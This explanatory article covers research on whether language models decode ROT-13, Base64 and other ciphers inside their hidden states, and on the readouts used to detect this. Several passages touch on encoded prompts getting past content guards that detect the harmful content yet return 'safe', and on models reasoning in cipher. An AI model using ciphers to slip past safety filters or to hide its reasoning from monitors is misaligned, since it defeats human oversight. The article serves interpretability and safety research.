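# Do language models internally decode obfuscated or ciphered text? Reading recovered content from hidden states

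## What does it mean for a language model to decode text internally?

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It can often give a sensible reply even when a user misspells half the words in a question, spells it out letter by letter or puts it through a simple cipher. The model may do this by internal decoding, which means turning the disguised text back into ordinary words between its input and its output, without writing those words down. Internal decoding would leave traces in the numbers that the model computes along the way, and researchers can inspect those numbers in any model whose files they have.

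The vocabulary comes from cryptography. The original readable text is the plaintext, the altered text is the ciphertext, and the rule for converting one into the other is the key. "Ciphertext" here also includes text nobody meant to keep secret, such as a word with its letters jumbled.

### A sentence on its way through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that process text as a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers). A separate program, the tokenizer, first splits the text into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary of usually tens or hundreds of thousands. A common word has its own entry, but the tokenizer builds a rare word from several shorter ones. For example, it would typically split "The machine stopped." into four tokens: "The", "machine", "stopped" and the full stop.

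The model looks up each token's embedding, a vector of perhaps several thousand numbers, in a table. At this stage the vector for "machine" is the same in every sentence. The vectors then pass through a series of layers, often several dozen. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier positions, so the vector at "stopped" can include the fact that a machine did the stopping. A small feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their result to the vector already there. The vector at one position after a given layer is a hidden state, so four tokens and forty layers make 160 hidden states.

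After the last layer, the output layer compares the hidden state with a vector for every entry in the vocabulary, gives each entry a score and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. *Training a Tokenizer for Free with Private Federated Learning* (2022) sets out the standard formal definition, in which the probability of a whole text is a product over its tokens:

P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

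The model therefore uses the final-layer hidden state at "machine" to predict the next word, perhaps "stopped" or "was", and that state may no longer resemble "machine". Finding the word the model has just received usually requires looking in earlier layers.

The number of layers also limits how much computation a model can do internally. Each pass through the layers produces one token, so any decoding that the model doesn't write out has to fit within a few dozen layers. Each written token then joins the input for the next pass, which lets a model that writes out its working do a much longer calculation than one that must answer at once.

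### Ways of altering a word

The experiments on internal decoding use quite different alterations, and the differences affect what a model would have to do to undo them.

| Alteration | Rule | "machine" becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | Change, drop or add a letter | mashine |
| Scrambling | Jumble the inner letters | mahcine |
| Splitting | Put a separator between the letters | m-a-c-h-i-n-e |
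| Letter substitution, Caesar | Move each letter 3 places forward | pdfklqh |
| Letter substitution, ROT-13 | Move each letter 13 places forward | znpuvar |
| Token substitution | Swap each token for another from a fixed list | harbour (for example) |
| Transposition | Move the letters by a rule, here reversal | enihcam |
| Encoding, Base64 | Rewrite the underlying bytes in 64 characters | bWFjaGluZQ== |

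Maskey, Zhu and Naseem (2025), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Mismatched-Generalization*, use the same three headings of substitution, transposition and encoding for classical ciphers, and count Morse code as an encoding. Scrambling resembles transposition, but a random scramble has no key, so the only way to recover the word is to find one that fits the letters. Token substitution is unusual because its ciphertext consists of ordinary tokens that already have other meanings. If the substitution list is one-to-one, the cipher is bijective, and anyone with the list can reverse it.

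Base64 takes three bytes at a time and writes their 24 bits as four characters of six bits each. In "machine", "mac" becomes "bWFj", "hin" becomes "aGlu", and "e" becomes "ZQ" followed by two equals signs as padding. Because the six-bit groups don't line up with the eight-bit letters, a letter of plaintext has no fixed counterpart in the ciphertext. The "a" in "machine" would be encoded differently if the word began one letter later.

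ROT-13 is simpler. It moves each letter 13 places forward in the alphabet, so "machine" becomes "znpuvar". The letter m, for example, moves from 13th place to 26th, which is z. The letter n would move to place 27, so it wraps around to a. Because the alphabet has 26 letters, applying ROT-13 a second time restores the original word.

A person with a pencil can decode "znpuvar" easily, but a language model receives token numbers instead of letters, and this string is very unlikely to have its own number. A tokenizer might split it into "zn", "pu" and "var", though the split varies between tokenizers. These pieces stand for "ma", "ch" and "ine", which are not meaningful parts of "machine", and "var" is a familiar token from program code, where it declares a variable. The model therefore starts from three embeddings unrelated to machines. To decode the word, it would need to have learned which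 letters each piece contains, shift each letter, and join the results across three positions. It cannot just memorise a decoded version of each piece, because the same letters may be split differently in another word.

Maskey and colleagues point out that ciphers work on characters, whereas models work on parts of words. This mismatch also appears in an older experiment, *CipherSniffer* (2023), which trained classifiers to identify the cipher used on a text. Classifiers that relied on a fixed set of pretrained word vectors scored only about 70 to 80% on substitution and on transposition, probably because the ciphers had turned so many words into strings outside the vocabulary. Classifiers with sub-word tokens averaged 96.13% overall. But identifying a cipher is much easier than decoding the text, and a hidden state could encode that a text is in ROT-13 without encoding any of the message.

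### Four claims under one name

Suppose a model receives the question "Is a znpuvar alive?" and answers "No". Saying that the model decoded "znpuvar" could mean four different things, which are easy to confuse.

In the weakest sense, a model decodes text internally if the plaintext can be computed from its hidden states. Any procedure that recovers a word such as "machine" from those vectors, however elaborate, would be sufficient evidence. But ROT-13 destroys no information, so the plaintext can also be computed from the ciphertext itself. A powerful enough procedure can do all the deciphering, and its success then shows only that the layers have preserved the letters.

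A stronger claim is that a simple readout can recover the plaintext. A readout is any method that turns a hidden state into a word, a label or a score. The usual simple one is a probe, a linear classifier trained on labelled hidden states. A simple readout can do less of the decoding itself, but it can still do some. For example, a probe trained on hidden states for "zn", "pu", "var" with the label "machine" may just have memorised the pairing. The evidence therefore has to include tests on words that were absent from the probe's training and a comparison with a task whose labels are arbitrary.

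Recovery means that the model has converted the ciphered word into the internal representation it uses for that word in ordinary text. This is what most people would take "decoding" to mean. Such a representation plausibly exists, because models regularly have to assemble words from pieces in ordinary text. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) found that they tend to do this progressively, with hidden states that correspond first to longer and longer beginnings of the word and only later to the whole word. To show recovery from ciphertext, a researcher needs a readout fixed in advance on plaintext, such as a probe trained only on readable text or the logit lens, which applies the model's own output layer to an earlier hidden state. If such a readout returns "machine" at the last piece of "znpuvar", the readout itself cannot have learned the cipher, because it was not fitted to any ciphertext.

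Finally, the model may use the recovered word for its answer. A readout alone cannot establish this, because it does not change the hidden state. The evidence has to come from an intervention that replaces the part of the hidden state representing "machine" with the part representing "rabbit". The model likely uses the word if this changes the answer from "No" to "Yes" while an equally large change in an unrelated direction does not.

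A model can represent decoded content in its hidden states without using it, which matters in practice for content guards, the separate classifiers that screen prompts for a chatbot. In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on a guard's hidden states for plaintext prompts and applied it to encoded prompts. For some encoded prompts, the probe detected harmful content but the guard still returned "safe". They note that this does not prove the guard could have used the content in its verdict, because they did not intervene on it.

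A model could also use a ciphered word without recovering it. It could build up a few facts about "znpuvar" (man-made, not alive) and answer from those, without its hidden state ever coming to resemble the one for "machine". A readout can also miss information that is present, since a linear probe detects only what the hidden state encodes linearly. On genuine ciphers, where their probe had no usable signal, Zhang and colleagues record the result as "unmeasured" rather than "not decoded". That seems right, though it is harder to stick to than it sounds, because a blank result is easily taken as evidence that the model did not decode the text.

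### Why a correct answer leaves the question open

A correct answer alone does not show that a model decoded the text internally, because the model could have reached that answer in at least three other ways.

A language model may decode a message by writing out the plaintext before it replies. Sweigart (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?*, gave several chat models a single ROT-13 message that asked them to address the user as Christopher. In its visible reasoning, one of them, DeepSeek, identifies the cipher, lists the letters with their replacements and assembles the words one by one. The plaintext is then part of the model's input when it composes its reply, so hidden states from that point on will contain the plain words simply because the model has just read them.

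Writing out intermediate steps can help a model decipher text, as Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) show in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*. They enciphered seven-letter strings, each exactly two tokens long, using every alphabet shift from 1 to 25, and asked GPT-4 for the original. GPT-4 scored zero at most shifts when it had to answer directly, but averaged 32% when the prompt told it to work letter by letter. It was almost perfect on an equivalent task that used numbers instead of letters, with the steps written out, so it could do the arithmetic of shifting.

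A model may also guess a word instead of decoding it. In "The washing znpuvar flooded the kitchen", the readable words are enough to identify "machine" without shifting any letters. Models can guess even without a surrounding sentence. Prabhakar and colleagues compared common words such as "mariner" with nonsense such as "xcbrouw". A system that only applied the rule would do equally well on both, but GPT-4's accuracy could rise from 26% to 70% when the answer was more probable. Guessing did not explain all the results, though. Accuracy also tended to fall as the shift grew, measured in whichever direction was shorter, which is what one would expect if the model was really shifting letters but making errors. The exception was a spike at 13, the largest shift by this measure. Prabhakar and colleagues take the spike as a sign of memorisation, because ROT-13 is by far the most common shift on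 the internet, where people use it to hide spoilers.

The model may instead learn the task directly on the ciphertext. If it sees enough examples, such as "znpuvar" (machine) labeled not alive and "enoovg" (rabbit) labeled alive, it can treat the cipher as a foreign language and learn its words from use. *Rashid* (2026) reports a similar experiment, which enciphered whole languages by letter substitution and gave a model word meanings and sample translations. The model failed when told to decipher the text before translating it, and it consistently guessed that enciphered Hindi, Telugu, Turkish and French were English. *Rashid* concludes that any translation ability the model showed came from learning the enciphered language as presented.

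### What current models can decode in the open

Open decoding ability still matters for the choice of experiment, because there is little point in searching the hidden states for decoded text if the model cannot handle the cipher at all. In tests, 2024 models did well mainly on well-known ciphers. When Maskey and colleagues used prompts that asked for explanations, Claude 3.5 recovered the exact plaintext for 98% of Caesar texts, 96% of Morse and 92% of Atbash, which reverses the alphabet. GPT-4o did so for 66%, 81% and 12%. Both scored zero on the rail fence cipher, a transposition, and about 1% on Vigenère, a substitution whose shift changes from letter to letter. Maskey and colleagues infer that models decode only what was in their training data. That conclusion is rather strong, given that Prabhakar and colleagues saw GPT-4 partly succeed at rare shifts once it wrote out the steps. *CipherBank*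 (2025), which covers similar ciphers, found that reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer, did much better than other models.

The preference for familiar shifts has faded slowly. *Strategy-Induct* (2026), which tests a method for generating better prompts, improved results more on the less common shifts, possibly because the prompts spelled out how to wrap round the end of the alphabet. However, its comparison included older models such as Llama 3.1 405B, and newer models have improved. In Sweigart's test of April 2026, models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google all read the ROT-13 message, while Anthropic's Opus 4.6 gave no answer because a safety filter stopped the chat. Sweigart concludes that even "instant" models can read the cipher, but the replies from all three successful models came with some reasoning text, so the test doesn't show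 what they could do without it.

Commercial models now decode Base64 and hexadecimal, which writes each byte as two digits, almost routinely. In a control experiment by Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, the small models Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash each recovered at least 86 of 87 Base64 messages and at least 53 of 56 hexadecimal ones. Small open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, are less dependable. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026) describes models that say they have decoded a Base64 message and then give an unrelated answer, in one case a recipe for tomato sauce. This is a problem for research on hidden states, which depends on open weights.

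Writing in cipher is a separate skill from reading it. *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025) reports that prompting failed to make Llama 3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen3 models reason in legible ROT-13, even for a question as easy as the capital of Hawaii. Claude 3.5 Haiku could do it, but its weights are not public.

The most extreme case is a model that breaks a cipher without the key. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026) tests whether models can produce a working attack on a cryptographic scheme. On its first tier of tasks, success rates ranged from 65.3% for the open-weight GLM-5.2 to 85.7% for Claude Mythos 5. *GPT-6 Astra Solves a WWI German Radio Cipher* (prinz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved a German radio message from the First World War in September 2026. The same month, it broke an Enigma message that had resisted earlier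 attempts. According to an account quoted in *GPT-6 Astra Breaks an Old Enigma Message* (Schneier, 2026), the model guessed that a place name, Rosenow, occurred twice in the plaintext, then wrote its own Enigma simulator and a program to search for the key. The search that found the key ran in ordinary software outside the network, so this result is not evidence that any hidden state decoded the German text.

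## How can a recovered word be read out of a hidden state?

In the earlier example, "Is a znpuvar alive?", the model has a hidden state after every layer at "var", the last piece of the ciphered "machine". That state is a list of unlabeled numbers, so a readout has to translate it into words. Most readouts apply the model's own output layer to the state or compare it with vectors from ordinary text, while some newer ones give it to a language model that describes it in words. All of them make some assumption about how a layer stores words, and their errors usually come from that assumption.

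### The logit lens

A model already contains a dictionary of sorts in its output layer, which scores every vocabulary entry against the final hidden state. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, proposed applying the same step to hidden states from earlier layers:

p = softmax(W_U · norm(h_ℓ))

Here h_ℓ is the hidden state after layer ℓ, norm is the rescaling the model applies before its output layer, and W_U is the output matrix, with one row per vocabulary entry. Multiplying W_U by the rescaled hidden state gives each entry a score, or logit. Softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so the final values add up to 1.

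Suppose a toy model has two numbers per hidden state and a three-word vocabulary, whose output vectors are (1, 1) for "machine", (1, −1) for "rabbit" and (0, 1) for "the". If we leave out the rescaling, the hidden state (2, 1) gives "machine" a score of 3 and the other two words a score of 1 each. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities of about 79% for "machine" and 11% for each of the others.

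The logit lens can work because the final state is h_ℓ plus everything the later layers add. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) point out in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the lens amounts to setting those additions to zero. But the layers don't have to use the same coordinates. nostalgebraist notes that a network could rotate the vector at each layer without losing information, and the lens would then return nonsense. In the toy model, a quarter-turn changes (2, 1) into (1, −2). The vector still contains the information about "machine", but the lens returns "rabbit" with 98% probability.

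Models vary widely in how well they fit the assumption. On GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, the lens's guesses become more sensible from layer to layer. Belrose and colleagues found that the lens worked poorly on several other models, including GPT-Neo, BLOOM and the smallest OPT model. For BLOOM and OPT, its top guess in more than half the layers was often the input token at that position. On "znpuvar", the lens would then return "var", which isn't evidence for or against the model having decoded the word.

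The lens is also biased toward some words regardless of the text. Belrose and colleagues measured this bias in GPT-Neo-2.7B by averaging the lens's probabilities over many texts and comparing them with the averages from the final layer. The gap was around 4 to 5 bits for most layers. For comparison, the same measure gave a gap of 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of a small Pythia model and one about 75 times its size. So a researcher who finds "machine" in a readout should also check how often it appears for unrelated texts.

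### Which position to read

A model's output layer predicts the next token, so the logit lens at one position mostly shows predictions for the token after it. In GPT-2, nostalgebraist found that the readouts "almost never look like the input". Researchers can therefore easily look for a recovered word at the wrong position.

In "The washing znpuvar flooded the kitchen", "znpuvar" stands for "machine". At "washing", the model has not yet received any ciphertext, because attention can't reach later tokens. A readout there may well return "machine", but only because the model expects it as the next word. It would return the same if the sentence continued with "line". The model has two letters of the cipher at "zn" and doesn't have the whole word until "var", so a decoding based on the whole word can appear only at "var" or later. Yet the logit lens at "var" is likely to return a guess at the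 next word, perhaps "broke" or "was", even if the model has deciphered "znpuvar" perfectly.

Finding "machine" in the state at "washing" is therefore poor evidence of decoding. The model may also have decoded the word even if "machine" doesn't appear at "var". Context still affects the reading at "var", because attention has carried information from "washing" forward to that position. "Is a znpuvar alive?" is a better test sentence because the words around "znpuvar" don't give it away. When a model writes in cipher, its plan for the next ciphered token should be in the state just before that token.

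### The tuned lens

To deal with coordinates that change between layers, Belrose and colleagues add a correction before the output layer. For each layer they fit a matrix A_ℓ and a vector b_ℓ, which together make up an affine map:

p = softmax(W_U · norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ))

In the toy model, the trained A would undo the quarter-turn, and "machine" would rank first again. Researchers find A and b by running the model on ordinary text and adjusting both until the lens's probabilities are as close as possible to those the model produces after its last layer. They measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.

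The lens is trained to match the model's own prediction rather than the correct answer, so training does not push it to learn information that the model lacks. This helps in work on ciphers, because a lens fitted on ordinary text has had no opportunity to learn ROT-13. The lens is also fairly small. With 4,096 numbers per hidden state and a vocabulary of 50,000, a separate output matrix for each layer would contain about 205 million numbers per layer, whereas A contains about 17 million. A lens fitted on one model also works well on fine-tuned versions of it, which is useful when researchers have trained a model further to use a cipher.

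Training the tuned lens to predict the model's eventual output also has a drawback, because a recovered word is usually an intermediate step toward that output. If the model is about to answer "No" to "Is a znpuvar alive?", the tuned lens may return "No" from a state that still represents "machine". *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026) reported that the tuned lens skipped ahead in this way on prompts with unspoken intermediate steps, and that it was less useful for such steps than the plain logit lens.

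### Comparing the state with vectors from ordinary text

The model has a second dictionary at its other end, the embedding table. A readout can score every token t by multiplying its embedding e_t with the hidden state:

s_t = e_t · h_ℓ

A high score for "machine" at "var" would suggest that the early layers had turned the three pieces into something like the input vector for "machine". This seems a natural way for a model to handle typos and split words, because the later layers could then process the word as usual. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for input and output, so this readout gives nearly the same results as the logit lens. Many newer models use separate matrices, so the two readouts can disagree.

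The input-embedding readout relies on a layer still using the coordinates of the input, which may stop being true very early. In GPT-2, nostalgebraist found that the state after the first layer already resembled the final output more than the input. The input token often ranked in the hundreds or thousands among some 50,000 entries, well above chance but far from the top. Some tokens lasted longer, notably "plasma" in a passage that later repeated it, perhaps because the word is rare. On ciphertext, the token most likely to survive is "var", so a researcher has to look for "machine" below it in the ranking.

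Another approach skips the dictionaries and uses the original word's own hidden state. The researcher runs the model on "Is a machine alive?" and on "Is a znpuvar alive?", takes the state h′ at "machine" and the state h at "var" from the same layer, and computes the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(h, h′) = (h · h′) / (‖h‖ ‖h′‖)

The cosine similarity between the hidden states for the ciphered word and the plain word is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If it rises from layer to layer, the representation of the ciphered word is apparently becoming more like that of the plain word. This comparison is close to a direct test of recovery, does not depend on the output layer, and works for words of any length.

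Cosine similarity can be high even between unrelated words, because hidden states often share a large common component. If "machine" is (10, 1) and "rabbit" is (10, −1), their cosine similarity is 0.98, although they have opposite signs in the only coordinate that distinguishes them. Similarly, in Pythia 12B, Belrose and colleagues found two outlier dimensions, introduced at layer 4, that dominate the variation in later hidden states. The two test sentences also differ in only one word, which raises the similarity further. A cosine similarity of 0.9 between "znpuvar" and "machine" therefore means little without the figure for "znpuvar" and "rabbit" to compare it with. The rank of the right word among many candidates is more useful.

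Subtracting a baseline removes much of the common component. In the toy case, taking (10, 0) away from both vectors leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions. Applied to several examples of a word or idea c, the same step gives a concept vector:

v_c = (mean hidden state for c) − (mean hidden state for a baseline set)

Gurnee and colleagues made a vector v_c for each concept c by asking a model to "Tell me about" the concept, recording the state just before it answered, and subtracting a baseline, the mean state for 100 other concepts. To look for c in ciphertext, a researcher would subtract the baseline from the ciphered word's state as well and take the cosine with v_c. The result depends heavily on the baseline. A vector for "machine" made by subtracting the average of animals and fruits will probably also respond to "engine", and perhaps to any man-made object. The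 position matters too, since the state just before an answer may represent a word differently from the state at the word itself.

### Trained probes

A linear probe learns its own dictionary. Given hidden states with labels, it fits a matrix W and a vector b so that

p(label | h) = softmax(W h + b)

gives the right label a high probability. For a yes-or-no label such as "alive", a single direction in the space of hidden states is enough. The probe doesn't need the layer to share coordinates with the input or the output. It needs only a linear encoding, meaning that some weighted sum of the numbers separates the labels.

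A probe can only return labels that the researcher thought of in advance. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) note in *Patchscopes* that probing is hard to scale when there are many classes or when nobody knows them all beforehand. A probe trained only on plaintext cannot have learned the cipher, but it may miss a word that the model has recovered in a slightly different form.

### The Jacobian lens

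Like the tuned lens, the Jacobian lens puts a matrix between the hidden state and the output layer. The difference is in where the matrix comes from. Gurnee and colleagues ask what would happen to the final layer if the hidden state at some position changed very slightly. The answer is a table of rates, called a Jacobian, in which each entry tells how much one number in a final-layer state changes per small change in one number of the earlier state. They compute it for the same position and for all later positions, and average over positions and over 1,000 prompts of ordinary text:

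J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for all t′ ≥ t

p = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, this lens is the same as the logit lens. Because the average includes later positions, the lens picks up words that the state makes the model more likely to produce at some point, even if they would make no sense as the next word. This makes the lens well suited to ciphered words. At "var", for example, "machine" is a poor guess for the next token, but a model that has interpreted the question correctly may well use the word in its reply.

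*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, gives the example "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". At the token "Jordan", the model retrieves facts about the player, including basketball, before the prompt mentions sport. "Basketball" is unlikely to follow "Jordan" directly, so the logit lens is at a disadvantage there. The reviewer also explains why the Jacobian should beat the tuned lens. The tuned lens fits a map to the final layer, which brings in everything that usually goes along with basketball. The Jacobian measures the effect of a tiny nudge to the state. The nudge is too small to set off those associations, so its effect stays closer to what the state already contains.

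An experiment on Anthropic's Claude models comes close to what a cipher study would need. The prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, yet the Jacobian lens recovered it from the middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the hidden state's "spider" component with an "ant" component, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step prompts like this one, such swaps produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

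These swaps also show a weakness of cosine comparisons. Gurnee and colleagues split their concept vectors into a part built from a few Jacobian-lens directions and a remainder. The Jacobian-lens part accounted for only 6 to 7% of the variance. But when they asked the model to think of an item and name it, swapping this part put a different item among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. Cosine similarity depends mostly on the remainder, so it could be high when the model can't report the word, or low when it can.

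In roughly the first third of the layers, the lens's readouts are mostly noise, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether the lens fails there or there is nothing for it to find. In the last few layers, it returns the next token. The readout can also include words that are merely related to the context. After a model had read only "shark" at the start of a list, the readout already contained "whale", "fish" and "submarine". A few words into a list of 80 related items, nearly all of them had appeared in the readout, including words the model had not yet read. A text about laundry might therefore produce "machine" without any deciphering.

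Of the inventors of the readouts discussed here, only Gurnee and colleagues, who developed the Jacobian lens, also tried a cipher. The experiments behind the logit lens, the tuned lens, Patchscopes and the natural language autoencoders described below used readable text. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest Jacobian-lens directions from the hidden state at each position, sparing any word that the model was about to output, and measured Sonnet 4.5's performance on 14 tasks. They did not look for plaintext in a readout. Sonnet's score for decoding a Caesar cipher fell well below that of the unmodified Haiku 4.5. Translation and sonnet writing also suffered, so the effect was not specific to ciphers, but multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification were hardly affected. Caesar decoding evidently needs something that these directions carry, which could be the plain words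 but could equally be the size of the shift or the letters worked out so far.

The reviewer reproduced the core findings on an open-weight model, Qwen 3.6 27B, with a lens computed from just 25 prompts of 128 tokens. A test on typos, a mild form of altered text, also replicated. The poetry and arithmetic results did not, possibly because of experimenter error or because the model is weaker. On questions with an unspoken intermediate step, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate, which the reviewer attributes to the questions being too easy. The reviewer expects the lens to miss some concepts and produce many false positives, and recommends it more for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. The reviewer also noticed that on ambiguous text, including a string of gibberish, Qwen's readout contained Chinese tokens that mean "what does this mean". A lens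 applied to ciphertext such as "znpuvar" may therefore show only that the model is confused.

An attempt to reproduce the Jacobian lens's advantage over the logit lens on GPT-2 failed. The Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in the small version and at 22 of 23 in the medium one, where it won the remaining layer by one place in the ranking. Fitting the small version's lens on 150 text sequences instead of 30 made no real difference. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the larger model has only 355 million parameters and GPT-2 suits the logit lens unusually well. The main measure was how highly each lens ranked the model's next token, which the Jacobian lens almost never finds in the early layers of Claude either. The Jacobian lens also did worse at predicting tokens up to five places ahead, which is closer to its purpose, but the attempt didn't test whether it could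 recover an unspoken intermediate word. Still, cipher experiments often use small open-weight models, so it makes sense to check first that the lens works on readable text in the same model.

### Words without a token of their own

The logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses can return only entries in the model's vocabulary. "Machine" has its own entry, but a tokenizer might build "marmalade" from "mar", "mal" and "ade". When a model reads "marmalade" in plain text, its state at "ade" may well represent the whole word, but no row of the output matrix corresponds to it. The lens might then return "jam", "orange" or something unreadable. A researcher who counts only exact matches would record that the model had not recovered the word, even though the lens could not have returned it.

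In one example from Gurnee and colleagues, the term "prompt injection" (an attack that hides instructions in a text) appears in the readouts as two separate tokens that a reader has to put together. Many models also split numbers into digits, so a model that has worked out twenty-two may represent it along a direction that matches no single token.

Even a word with its own token can appear as a different vocabulary entry. The vocabulary may have separate entries for "machine", "Machine", "machines" and "machine" with a space in front. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the lens returned the English "big" alongside the Chinese answer. The researcher has to decide beforehand which entries count as a hit, because a list drawn up afterwards can be fitted to almost any output. A longer list also produces more hits by chance. Choosing plaintext words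 that are single tokens avoids part of the problem. Gurnee and colleagues have also extended their lens to words and phrases of several tokens, though they suspect the extension could be improved. Cosine comparisons, concept vectors and probes are not limited to single tokens, because the researcher supplies the target.

### Having a language model describe the state

A language model can produce whole phrases, so several methods use one as the readout. Ghandeharioun and colleagues take a hidden state from one run of a model and insert it into another. For the cipher example, the first run would read "Is a znpuvar alive?", and the researcher would save the state at "var" after some layer. The second run reads an unrelated prompt that shows a few tokens each being repeated and ends in a placeholder, roughly "cat → cat; 135 → 135; ?". When it reaches a chosen layer, the researcher overwrites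 the placeholder's state with the saved one:

h*(placeholder, ℓ*) ← f(h(var, ℓ))

Here ℓ* is the layer of the second run that receives the vector, and f is a conversion that can leave the vector unchanged. The run then continues normally, and the model should repeat whatever the inserted state represents. With a different prompt, such as "Tell me facts about X", the method gives a description instead.

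Ghandeharioun and colleagues used this method to follow a name of several words through the layers. At the last token of "Alexander the Great", the descriptions went from Great Britain to the Great Depression and finally to Alexander the Great. One would hope to see similar gradual assembly at "var". In a separate comparison on 12 tasks about facts and common knowledge, the method used no training data, yet it beat trained probes on six tasks and did about equally well on five.

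Moving the state to a new prompt prevents the model from rereading "znpuvar" in the original sentence. But Ghandeharioun and colleagues warn that computation in the layers after the insertion can add information. This is a serious problem with ciphertext, because if the saved state contains only the seven cipher letters, the remaining layers of the second run might decipher them and produce "machine" even though the first run had not deciphered the word. Inserting the state at a late layer reduces this risk, but it also leaves fewer layers to interpret the state.

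A newer method from Anthropic trains models specially for the job. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives a hidden state h and writes a description z. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and has to rebuild the state. Training adjusts both to reduce the average squared error:

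L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the rebuilt state. A description that leaves out something important makes the state harder to rebuild, so the verbaliser has a reason to be informative. To stop the pair from inventing a private code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train them on readable summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. After full training, the rebuilt states accounted for 60 to 80% of the variance in the originals.

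These descriptions can cover more than a single token and mention things that nobody thought to look for. They also contain false statements. For example, a description for a text about Korean historical records named a source, the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", that the text did not mention. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and the overall rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. The reconstruction error is only a weak check on whether a claim is true. Deleting a true claim increased the error more than deleting a false one on average, but the difference was noisy in individual cases.

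The verbaliser is unreliable on details such as a recovered word. Given a state from a text about laundry, it could write "washing machine" from the theme alone. Because it is a full language model, it could also infer things that the state does not encode, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge. If a state contains the letters of "znpuvar" and the fact that they are in ROT-13, a verbaliser copied from a model that can decode ROT-13 might do the decoding itself. A linear readout is much less capable of this.

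Fraser-Taliente and colleagues place more trust in claims that recur at several neighbouring positions, and found that these were more often true. Recurrence helps less with a cipher, because a wrong guess based on the text's theme would recur too. A stricter check is to change only the ciphered word, replacing "znpuvar" (machine) with "enoovg" (rabbit), and see whether the description changes to match. A match would rule out a guess from the context, but the verbaliser could still have deciphered the word itself.

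The reconstructor can be used to test whether the model under study uses the recovered word. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description to mention a mouse, rebuilt a state from each version, and added the difference to the model's hidden state. The rhyme changed accordingly about half the time. Applying the same method after changing "machine" to "rabbit" in a description of the state at "var" would show whether the answer to "Is a znpuvar alive?" depends on the word in the verbaliser's description.

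## When is the probe doing the decoding itself?

A language model used as a readout may decipher a word itself. A linear probe is far less capable, but it can do the same with any cipher that always replaces a given word with the same other word, because it can learn the key from its training labels.

Suppose a token substitution uses "harbour" to stand for "machine". A researcher collects the hidden states at "harbour" from many sentences, labels them all "machine" and trains a probe on them. The probe can give the right label just by detecting the token "harbour", which the model received as input and usually still represents, so the model need not have deciphered anything. If the researcher had labelled the same states "rabbit", the probe would have learned that label just as accurately.

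### A fixed substitution only changes the labels

Suppose the cipher covers 30 different words and each hidden state has 4,096 numbers. Average the states for each ciphered word at one layer, and write the 30 averages as the rows of a matrix H. The labels go into a 30-by-30 matrix Y, where each row has a 1 for the right plaintext word and 0 everywhere else. A linear probe with weights W fits the key perfectly if

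H Wᵀ = Y

The rows of H are almost certain to be linearly independent, which means that no row is a weighted sum of the others. The equation then always has a solution:

Wᵀ = Hᵀ (H Hᵀ)⁻¹ Y

This works for any Y. Thirty words have 30! (about 2.7 × 10³²) one-to-one keys, and for each key some W gives 100% accuracy. A linear probe can also fit every one of the roughly one billion ways to assign a yes-or-no label, such as "alive", to 30 words.

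In practice, hidden states vary from sentence to sentence, so accuracy may fall short of 100%. The true key still has no advantage, because changing the key only renames the rows of W. Each row produces the score for one plaintext word, and one of them will respond to "harbour". That row is called "machine" under the true key and "rabbit" under another key, but the numbers in it are the same.

Testing the probe on new sentences doesn't show whether the model or the probe is doing the decoding, because the sentences reuse the same 30 words. High accuracy shows that the probe can recognise the tokens in new contexts. With a letter cipher, it shows slightly more. To distinguish "znpuvar" from other ciphered words that end in "var", the probe needs a state that also contains information about "zn" and "pu", so the model must have combined the pieces, though it may not have deciphered them.

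### Control tasks and selectivity

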